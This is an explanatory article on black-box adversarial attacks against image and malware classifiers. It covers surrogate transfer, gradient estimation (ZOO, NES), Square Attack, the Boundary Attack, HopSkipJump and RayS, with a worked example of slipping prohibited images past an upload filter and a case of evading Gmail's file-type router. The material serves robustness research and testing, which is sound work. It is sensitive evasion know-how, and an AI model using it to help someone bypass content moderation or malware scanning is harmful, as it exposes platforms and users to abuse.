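# Black-Box Attacks as a Test of Deployed Machine-Learning Models

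## Adversarial inputs and what an attacker can see

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, but can see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Companies use machine-learning models to filter spam, scan email attachments for malware, screen photographs and answer questions in chat. In each case, some people stand to gain from the model's errors, but few of them have a copy of the model. Researchers disagree about whether a tester should therefore work from the outside, as a user would, or start with full knowledge of the model's internal details. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked at Google and later at Anthropic, has argued for both approaches, alongside various co-authors.

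The subject is older than today's neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms that the US standards agency NIST publishes, date the first such inputs against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. NIST's name for the practice is evasion: the attacker leaves the finished model alone and alters what goes into it. (Tampering with the data from which a model learns is poisoning, a different kind of attack.)

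Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider a social network that runs every picture users upload through a model that flags inappropriate content. The site posts the picture unless the model flags it, in which case the site blocks it and may slow down, suspend or close the user's account. The user learns only whether the site posted or blocked the picture.

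### Scores, labels and gradients

The model in that image filter is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It takes a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with 150,528 numbers for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The function also has parameters, often many millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs matched the right answers on a large collection of examples. The parameters stay fixed after training.

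For an input $x$, the classifier computes a score for every class. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a paper on attacks that use these scores, uses $P_c(x)$ for the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$, and the probabilities over all classes sum to 1. The class with the highest score is the label, and the $K$ highest-scoring classes are the top-$K$ labels. The image filter might have two classes and return 0.93 for "prohibited" and 0.07 for "allowed". The site then acts on the label "prohibited" without showing the uploader the scores.

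Attacks are easier for someone who has the model's parameters, because they can compute a gradient. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the picture, the rate at which the loss rises when that number rises slightly. With this list, an attacker can see which way to change every pixel at once, take a small step, compute the list again and repeat. The calculation runs backwards through every operation in the network, so it needs the parameters. Someone who has only the outputs must estimate the gradient from many queries (a query is one input sent to the target, with the output it returns) or attack without it.

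### What counts as an adversarial example

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. Take a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, a measure of distance $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for the classifier $f$ if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

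The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. For images, $D$ is usually one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many numbers changed. A common budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, which most viewers would struggle to notice.

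The distance between $x$ and $x'$ is a proxy for whether $x'$ still shows what $x$ showed, which is hard to define formally. If the uploader swaps the forbidden picture for one of a puppy, the filter is right to pass it and the uploader has gained nothing. Distance is a poor proxy for some inputs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied Gmail's attachment scanner and point out that a file is malware if it does harm when opened, however many of its bytes the attacker has changed. They still count changed bytes to gauge how hard the attack is and to compare defences. Distance suits the image filter better than it suits malware, but still imperfectly, because viewers have to recognise the content but never see the original. Visible noise may therefore matter very little to the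 uploader.

Some definitions of an adversarial input require only that the model misclassify the altered input $x'$. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) instead requires $f(x') \ne f(x)$, so the alteration must change the model's answer. The two definitions agree whenever the model classifies the original input $x$ correctly. When it doesn't, the first definition counts an attack as successful even if the attacker changes nothing, which raises the reported success rate. Many papers therefore start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly.

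An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. On a filter with two classes, the two are the same. On a classifier with a thousand classes they differ greatly, because it is easier to get a dog classified as anything else than as a fire engine. Where a service returns several labels, an untargeted attacker may need to do more than change the top one, and *GSBA$^K$* sets the goal of pushing the true label out of the top $K$.

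### Threat models and success rates

Whether an attack counts against a model depends on what its makers promised. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and a claim of robustness covers only attackers who fit that description. For the image filter, the attacker's goal might be to get a prohibited picture labelled "allowed"; getting a harmless picture blocked would not help this attacker. The attacker would be able to alter their own picture within the budget, upload some number of versions, and see whether each one appeared on the site. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters.

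The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack succeeds within its stated budget. The rate is meaningless without the budget. With an unlimited budget, every attack should reach 100%, if only by replacing the picture with one of another class, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve of success rate against budget.

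Nasr and colleagues measured how the success of attacks on Magika, a classifier that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file, depends on the number of bytes changed. With access to the model's parameters, they fooled it on over half of the files by changing fewer than three bytes, and on 90% by changing five. Those changes could break the file. When they attacked the same classifier but changed only bytes that an attacker can alter while the file still opens and runs, they needed up to 13 changes to reach 90% on each of seven common formats.

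An attack's success rate is also only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A better attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed, so even a rate of zero would not show that no adversarial example exists.

### Levels of access

The attacker's knowledge varies more from one deployment to the next than the other two parts of a threat model. NIST's guide calls attackers white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box if they fall in between. The terms have changed over time. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) called an attack white-box if the attacker had even some information about the model or its training data. Asking exactly what the attacker can see is more useful than relying on these labels.

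Attackers with the most access have the model's parameters. This includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model or attacks a product that contains one. Google had released Magika as open source, and Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail to confirm that the deployed version behaved like the public one. Attackers may also get access to models whose parameters were never published. Papernot and colleagues note that developers compress models and ship them to smartphones, where an attacker may recover the internals by reverse engineering.

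At the next level down, the attacker cannot see the parameters but receives the score of every class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a nudity detector that the company Clarifai sold as an online service. It returned the probability that a picture was unsafe. There were only two classes, so this also gave the probability that the picture was safe. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the attacker gets complete scores and can make unlimited queries. The model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters.

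Services with many possible labels return only the top few scores. Google Cloud Vision chooses among thousands of labels, but when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it, it returned at most ten, with confidence values that did not sum to 1. An attacker with this level of access cannot see a class's score once the class drops off the list.

The next kind of attacker sees only the label. A face-recognition lock reports a match or a mismatch, and Google Photos labels a user's pictures without giving scores. The uploader facing the image filter is also in this position, learning only whether each image was blocked and putting the account at risk each time one is. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the best-known early attack of this kind, makes the strong claim that neither gradients nor scores are available in most real-world settings. That fits the end users of a filter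 or a lock better than the paying customers of a cloud vision service, who do get scores.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot query the target at all before the real attempt. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware aimed at a victim whose scanner the attacker cannot reach. The attacker then has to develop the attack on a surrogate, a model they hold and use in place of the target, hoping that what fools the surrogate will also fool the target. Some mail scanners can be tested in advance, though. A company's private scanner may be out of reach, but anyone can open a Gmail account and send attachments to it.

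Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder attacks become when the attacker has less information. They ran targeted attacks on one classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

| What the attacker received | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
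| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At one upload a second, 2.7 million uploads take a month. These figures are for 2018 algorithms, and later ones need far fewer queries. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, a label-only attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries at a perturbation budget of 8/255, although it was untargeted, which is an easier goal. Regardless of the algorithms available, more access can never make the best possible attack worse, because an attacker who receives scores can always ignore them.

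Attackers may also know things they can't learn from queries, such as the architecture, the training code or roughly what data went into training. After the first attacks, Google changed the Magika parameters in Gmail and kept the new ones private. Nasr and colleagues then assumed an attacker who trained a surrogate using the public code and similar data. In their simplest test, the surrogate differed from the target only in the randomness of training. Changing ten bytes worked 35% of the time in that test, compared with at least 90% when the attacker had the real parameters. They call the attacker with the surrogate black-box, though gray-box would be closer under NIST's definitions.

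### The model and the system around it

An uploaded picture goes first to a website, which may crop, shrink and compress it before passing it to the classifier $f$. Sitawarin and colleagues write this preprocessing as a function $t$, so the attacker's target is $f(t(x))$ rather than $f(x)$. Cropping a picture from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 removes about 23% of it, and any change the attacker makes in the removed area has no effect. The classifier's output may then go through a threshold, a human reviewer or a rule about repeat offenders. Attacking $f$ directly, outside the system, therefore tests only the classifier rather than the whole system.

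Gmail's scanner first checks an attachment against signatures of known malware. File-type identifiers, including Magika, then route the attachment to a specialised scanner for, say, PDFs or Windows programs. The attack makes Magika mistake the file type, so that a malicious PDF goes to a scanner built for something else. Fooling Magika was not enough, however, because Gmail also applied other rules. It refused files ending in .exe, and files ending in .pdf appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. To get through, Nasr and colleagues removed the file extension, picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, and altered it to mislead older file-type tools as well. Gmail delivered the file to a second account of theirs.

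So the 90% success rate applies only to the router. The evidence for Gmail as a whole is one delivered file, which proves that the vulnerability existed but gives little indication of how often an attacker could have exploited it.

### Security tests and worst-case reliability

The appropriate threat model depends on why someone is attacking a model. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between wanting to stop a real adversary and wanting to know how badly a system can fail when nobody is attacking it.

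The second has to do with rare events. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker who searches for the failure on purpose may find it quickly, and if a powerful attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance will not find anything either. The quantity of interest is the average, over natural inputs, of the worst loss $L$ within the budget:

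$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right].$$

Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Attacks approximate it from below.

A security test of the image filter should put the tester in the uploader's position, attacking the whole website, learning only whether each image gets through, and making a limited number of attempts. The operator may reasonably rank a weakness that can be found only with the model's parameters below one that an uploader could find in an afternoon. That ranking has no basis for a self-driving car's vision system when the concern is an unusual combination of light and rain. The tester may as well use the parameters there, because there is no attacker whose limited knowledge the test should reproduce.

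## How an attack can work from outputs alone

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters cannot run the gradient calculation on it. The uploader facing the image filter can still send pictures and see how the filter responds, and researchers have found several ways to build an attack from those responses. The uploader can train a copy of the filter and attack the copy, or send many slightly different pictures and use the responses to work out how to change the picture. Most of the methods below date from 2016 to 2020, and their inventors tested them on image classifiers. Their query counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries it takes to attack another kind of system today.

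### Training a copy of the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model and uses them against the target. An attacker who already has a model for the same task needs no queries to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how an attacker without one can train a surrogate with almost no data, using only the labels the target returns.

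The simplest idea is to send the target random inputs and train on its answers. They tried this with random noise and the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target normally sees. So they started from a few realistic pictures instead:

1. Collect a small set of inputs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, ten pictures of each digit will do.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional network (one that scans a picture in small patches) for images.
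3. Send every picture $x$ in the set to the target and record its label, $f(x)$.
4. Train the surrogate on these pictures and labels.
5. Make a new picture from each old one, add the new pictures to the set, and go back to step 3.

The formula for a new picture is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \hat P_{f(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $\hat P_c$ is the surrogate's score for class $c$ and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore moves by $\lambda$ in whichever direction raises the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave. The attacker can compute this because the surrogate's parameters are the attacker's own. The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so an error there matters most, and the target's label for the new picture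 corrects it.

The set doubles every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then extended only 400 randomly chosen pictures in each later round, so ten rounds took 3,600 queries. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated changes in the same direction push pixels to the limits of pure black and pure white. With both changes, the surrogate agreed with a target network on 83% of test pictures after nine rounds, compared with 78% for the original procedure.

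Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can run any white-box attack on it. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\hat P(x), y)\big).$$

They tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind trained and hosted for them. The surrogate was only 81% accurate, compared with the target's 95%, but 84% of the adversarial examples built on it also fooled the target. Another surrogate started from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but 79% of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. They allowed large perturbations, though, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that is common for photographs. This is tolerable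 only because a black-and-white digit stays readable under heavy noise.

The same pattern appeared in a test on traffic signs, where a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy. An attacker apparently doesn't need a good copy of the model, as long as the same changes to an input fool both the copy and the original.

Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the surrogate's design has little effect on success, though their results only partly support this. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, 76% of the examples made with a surrogate of the same design as the target fooled the target, compared with 43% for a surrogate without convolutional layers. The gap narrowed when they allowed larger changes.

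The training procedure still needs a few realistic inputs to start from. *DaST* (2020) introduced a way to train a surrogate without any real data.

### Why adversarial examples carry over

Papernot and colleagues use the formula for the fast gradient sign method to offer an explanation of why an input built to fool one network can also fool another with different parameters. The change the method makes to a picture depends only on the signs of the gradient, one per pixel. If the surrogate and the target had the same signs everywhere, an attacker would make the same change with either model. If the signs were unrelated, the change would work no better than random noise against the target.

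They checked this by computing the gradient signs of both models on the digit pictures and applying a chi-square test, which tests whether two sets of outcomes are independent. Two random sets of signs scored 596, while the pairs of surrogate and target scored between 61,403 and 88,813, far too high for their signs to be independent. The agreement was strongest at the centre of the picture, where the digit is, and grew as the surrogate was trained.

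This shows that the gradients are related, but not that the relation explains how often attacks transfer. The surrogate with the lowest chi-square score produced the examples that transferred best. Papernot and colleagues did see fewer matching signs in surrogates whose examples transferred badly, but they present their account as an intuition and leave a formal treatment for later.

Later work has looked for ways to make examples transfer more reliably, and Suya and colleagues list several in their survey of 164 black-box attacks. Attackers can build one example against several surrogates at once, or shift and resize the picture during the attack so that the example doesn't depend on quirks of a single model. They can also attack the features a network computes in its middle layers, on the theory that different networks share more of these than of their final outputs.

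Transfer is weakest for targeted attacks. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained surrogates by Papernot's method and used them for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. The surrogate had the same design as the target, which should have helped, but at most 11% of the attacks succeeded. Their own method, which queries the target directly and uses its scores, succeeded on 97%.

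### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

ZOO is a score-based attack, meaning that it reads the target's confidence scores. It first turns the scores into a single number for the attacker to push down. For an untargeted attack this is the margin between the true class $y$ and its closest rival:

$$m(x') = \log P_y(x') - \max_{c \ne y} \log P_c(x').$$

The attack has succeeded once $m$ drops below zero. If the image filter gives a picture 0.93 for "prohibited" and 0.07 for "allowed", the margin is $m = \ln 0.93 - \ln 0.07 \approx 2.5867$. Chen and colleagues take logarithms because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which would otherwise obscure changes in the others.

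The attacker now needs the slope of $m$ with respect to each number in the picture. Let $e_i$ be a picture that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and let $h$ be a tiny step. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives

$$m(x + h e_i) = m(x) + h\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} + \frac{h^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x_i^2} + O(h^3),$$

$$m(x - h e_i) = m(x) - h\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} + \frac{h^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x_i^2} + O(h^3).$$

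Subtracting the second line from the first cancels $m(x)$ and the squared term. Dividing by $2h$ leaves the slope:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

with an error that shrinks as $h^2$. ZOO uses $h = 0.0001$. Suppose that raising one colour value by this amount gives the filter's margin as 2.5865, and lowering it by the same amount gives 2.5869. The slope is $-0.0004/0.0002 = -2$, so the uploader should raise that value. The underlying probabilities differ by less than 0.00003 in this example, so the method also depends on a service that returns scores to about five decimal places.

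Estimating each slope takes two queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so estimating the full gradient for one step takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient with one backward pass through the network.

Chen and colleagues estimate the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, using 256 queries, then adjust those values and pick again. They also reduce the number of values to adjust by designing a noise picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, and enlarging it to full size before adding it to the photograph. If the small picture isn't flexible enough, they move up to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. At the larger sizes, they sample more often from regions where earlier changes were large, which tend to lie on the main object.

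They tested this on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier that takes 299-by-299-pixel pictures. They limited each untargeted attack to 384,000 queries, enough to estimate 192,000 slopes. The attack worked on 89% of 150 pictures, with changes about three times as large as those of a white-box attack but still hard to see. A targeted attack took many more queries. They chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted the untargeted attack and tried to get it classified as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they did not gradually enlarge the noise picture.

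### Estimating it from random directions

Ilyas and colleagues cut this cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, adds random noise to the whole picture, subtracts the same noise from the original picture, and compares the two scores. In a targeted attack the score is $P_t$, the probability of the target class $t$. The estimate from $n$ such pairs is

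$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2 n \sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P_t(x + \sigma u_i) - P_t(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, as long as the picture, and $\sigma$ is a small scale, 0.001 in their experiments.

The formula works because, for small $\sigma$, the bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is close to the slope of $P_t$ along $u_i$, which equals the dot product $g \cdot u_i$ with the true gradient $g$. Each pair therefore contributes $(g \cdot u_i)\,u_i$, the random direction scaled by how steeply the score rises along it. The entry at position $j$ is

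$$(g \cdot u)\,u_j = g_j u_j^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} g_k u_k u_j.$$

On average, $u_j^2$ is 1 and $u_k u_j$ is 0 for $k \neq j$, because the random numbers are independent. The estimate of $g_j$ is therefore correct on average, however few pairs the attacker uses.

With few pairs, a single estimate is very noisy. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 points, or 25 pairs, for a classifier whose input has 268,203 values. The cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. But the estimate still points slightly in the right direction, and it takes 50 queries instead of 536,406. The attacker moves every pixel a little according to the sign of the estimate, clips the picture back to the perturbation budget, and repeats. A running average over past estimates removes some of the noise. Their targeted attacks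 took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

They also adapted the method to a service that returns only the top label and its score. The attacker can't start from the original picture, because the service wouldn't return a score for the target class. Instead, the attack starts with a photograph of the target class and gradually changes it to resemble the original. After each change, it uses NES to raise the target class's score so that it remains the top label.

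### Random search without a gradient

Another way to save queries is to stop estimating gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead uses random search, which makes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls, and undoes it otherwise. This simple method works well here because the random changes are carefully chosen.

The $\ell_\infty$ version starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour by the full budget $\epsilon$, at random. Then the attacker repeats the following steps until the label changes or the queries run out:

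1. Choose the side of a square from a fixed schedule that starts large and shrinks.
2. Put the square at a random position in the picture.
3. For each of the three colours, choose at random whether every pixel in the square goes to $\epsilon$ above its original value or $\epsilon$ below it.
4. Send the picture to the target, and keep the square only if the margin is lower than before.

In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and each cover 5% of the area. The width drops to 35 pixels after ten queries and to 25 after fifty. The large squares make fast progress early on, and the attack then uses smaller ones for finer adjustments.

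The changes always move values as far from the original as the rules allow because earlier work had found that successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually do this to nearly every value. The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer processes the picture in small square windows. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape does, so it has the most scope to change what the layer computes.

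Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices one by one on ResNet-50, another common ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05. When they changed scattered pixels independently, successful attacks took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Starting from stripes rather than a random start helped mostly with easy pictures, and lowered the median from 26 queries to 11.

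With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, the untargeted attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures for each of three ImageNet classifiers, and its average query count ranged from 31 to 197. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures. The query counts cover only successful attacks, but so few failed that this makes little difference. Since the method never computes or estimates a gradient, it also works on some models whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

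The attack does less well under an $\ell_2$ budget, where changing one pixel leaves less budget for the others. In that setting it averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 7% of pictures. Suya and colleagues find a similar pattern across the literature. Methods that estimate gradients tend to be better at finding the smallest change that fools the model, while random search tends to be better at finding any such change within a fixed budget, particularly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

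Random search can work because a picture can have many adversarial examples nearby. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a simple local search on the same pictures many times with different random seeds. The runs ended at different successful changes, often in different parts of the picture. Zarzecki and Arabas then tried several general-purpose optimisers on CIFAR-10. With perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, most of the optimisers fooled the classifier on the majority of pictures, but with a budget of 0.01 almost none of the attacks worked, because such a tight budget rules out most adversarial examples.

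### Walking along the boundary

None of these methods works directly when the target returns only a label. If the uploader changes a prohibited picture slightly, the site still blocks it whether the change helped or hurt, so every finite difference is zero.

Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this by building a score out of labels. They add small random noise to a picture 50 times and count how many of the noisy copies still get the target label. A picture deep inside the target class keeps the label in every copy, while one near the edge loses it in some. NES then uses the share of copies that keep the label in place of the missing score. But each of the 50 points in an NES estimate now needs 50 queries, so each step takes 2,500, which explains most of the 2.7 million queries in their label-only test.

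Most decision-based attacks, which use only the target's final label, instead start from a picture that the target already gets wrong and try to make it look like the original. The surface where the label flips is the decision boundary, and the closest adversarial examples lie just across it.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which follows the model's decision boundary by trial and error. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model labels differently from the original image, and a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeatedly takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small step towards the original. If the model still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

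The attacker has to keep adjusting the length of both steps. Up close, a smooth boundary looks flat, so about half of all random sideways steps from a point on it should land on the adversarial side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If half or more do, the attacker can lengthen them. The step towards the original follows a similar rule. It has to shrink as the picture gets closer to the original, and the attack ends when the step length is close to zero.

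The resulting examples are about as close to the originals as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the typical change was smaller than that of a well-known white-box attack by Carlini and the computer scientist David Wagner, and slightly larger than that of another, DeepFool. The black-box attack needed 1.2 million queries on average, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. An attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop far earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, a picture that the classifier still labelled as a Dalmatian looked to a person like an ordinary cat.

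### A binary search by hand

The Boundary Attack creeps towards the original in small steps. It is much quicker to draw a straight line between the two pictures and find where on that line the label flips. Let $x$ be the original, which the filter blocks, and let $x_0$ be a picture that it allows. Any mixture of the two has the form

$$z(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_0,$$

so $\alpha = 0$ is the original and $\alpha = 1$ is the allowed picture. The uploader wants the smallest $\alpha$ that gets through. Suppose that the label flips at $\alpha = 0.37$, which the uploader doesn't know. The uploader tries the midpoint, sees which half must contain the flip, and tries the midpoint of that half.

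| Query | $\alpha$ | Site's response | The flip lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | posted | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | blocked | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | posted | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | blocked | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3438 | blocked | 0.3438 and 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.3594 | blocked | 0.3594 and 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.3672 | blocked | 0.3672 and 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.3711 | posted | 0.3672 and 0.3711 |
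| 9 | 0.3691 | blocked | 0.3691 and 0.3711 |
| 10 | 0.3701 | posted | 0.3691 and 0.3701 |

Each query halves the interval. After ten queries, its width is $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$, just under one thousandth. In general, reaching a tolerance of $\tau$ takes $\log_2(1/\tau)$ queries, rounded up, so making the interval a thousand times narrower takes ten more queries. The site blocked six of the ten uploads, and each blocked upload may count against the account.

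If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search still finds one of the crossings, because one end of the interval is always blocked and the other always allowed. That crossing may not be the closest to the original. Even the closest crossing on this line may be far from the best adversarial example, since 37% of an unrelated picture is easy to see. The attacker therefore needs a line that crosses the boundary closer to the original.

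### Recovering a direction from yes-or-no answers

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) found a way to choose a step instead of taking one at random. They noticed that the Boundary Attack wastes information by discarding failed steps, since each failure shows which side of the boundary that step leads to. (The Chens who led the work on ZOO, HopSkipJump and RayS are three different people.)

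HopSkipJump starts from a picture $z$ that a binary search has placed right next to the boundary. The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, all of length 1, takes a tiny step of length $r$ from $z$ along each, and queries the target at each new point. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the result is adversarial and $-1$ if it isn't. The estimated direction is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b.$$

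A small case in two dimensions shows why this works. Suppose that the boundary is a vertical line through $z$, with the adversarial side to the right. The attacker tries four directions:

- $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ points right, so the answer is $+1$ and it contributes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$.
- $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ also points right and contributes $(0.8,\ -0.6)$.
- $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ points left, so the answer is $-1$ and it contributes its reverse, $(0.8,\ -0.6)$.
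- $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$ points left and contributes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$.

The average is $(0.7,\ 0.1)$, which points almost straight to the right, the direction directly away from the boundary. Every contribution has a positive first component because the attacker reverses the directions that failed. The vertical components have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The cancellation is far less complete in a picture with 150,528 values, but the principle is the same. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as $r$ goes to zero, provided that the boundary is smooth. The yes-or-no answers do not reveal the gradient's magnitude, but the attacker only needs its direction.

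In practice, $z$ sits slightly on the adversarial side, since the binary search stops at a picture that still fools the target. More than half of the answers then tend to be $+1$, which adds noise to the average. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the mean answer $\bar\phi$ from each one:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b.$$

The attacker then jumps from $z$ along $\hat v$, deeper into the adversarial region. If the target returns the right label there, the attacker halves the jump and tries again. Once a jump succeeds, the attacker runs a binary search from the new point back towards the original to find another boundary point, usually closer to the original than the last one. The next round begins there.

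Most of the queries go into estimating the direction. The first round uses 100 random directions, and the number grows with the square root of the round number, so round 25 uses 500. The binary searches take few queries, even though they are far more precise than the one above. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and the $\ell_2$ norm, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a tolerance of about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries to reach.

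The comparison of the two attacks used 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 classifier, with the same number of queries for each attack. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance between the adversarial example and the original, so a smaller number means a better attack.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
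| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to notice. In the untargeted test, HopSkipJump reached a smaller distance with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. In the targeted test, white-box attacks reach a distance of about 1, and HopSkipJump did not get close to that within 25,000 queries.

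*RayS* (Chen, 2020) further reduced the number of queries that label-only attacks need in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It considers only directions in which every value in the picture moves by the same amount, some up and some down, and it doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker uses binary search to find how far to go along one such ray before the label changes, then reverses the signs in one block of the picture to get a new ray. A single query at the best distance so far shows whether the new ray is an improvement. Most are not, and the attacker drops them without running another binary search. The blocks start large and get smaller, much like the squares in Square Attack.

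### Using a surrogate to save queries

Attackers can also combine a surrogate with queries to the real target, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. An adversarial example that almost transfers is a good starting point for a query-based attack, since it may already be close to the decision boundary. One variant of the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries because it uses the surrogate's gradient to help choose its steps, instead of choosing them purely at random. Each query and the target's answer also form a new labelled example, which the attacker can use to improve the surrogate.

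These savings depend on having a surrogate that resembles the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that comparisons of query counts leave out the computing needed to train the surrogate, which is considerable for an ImageNet-scale classifier. This objection matters less when the attacker can download a suitable model.

### How far the query counts fell

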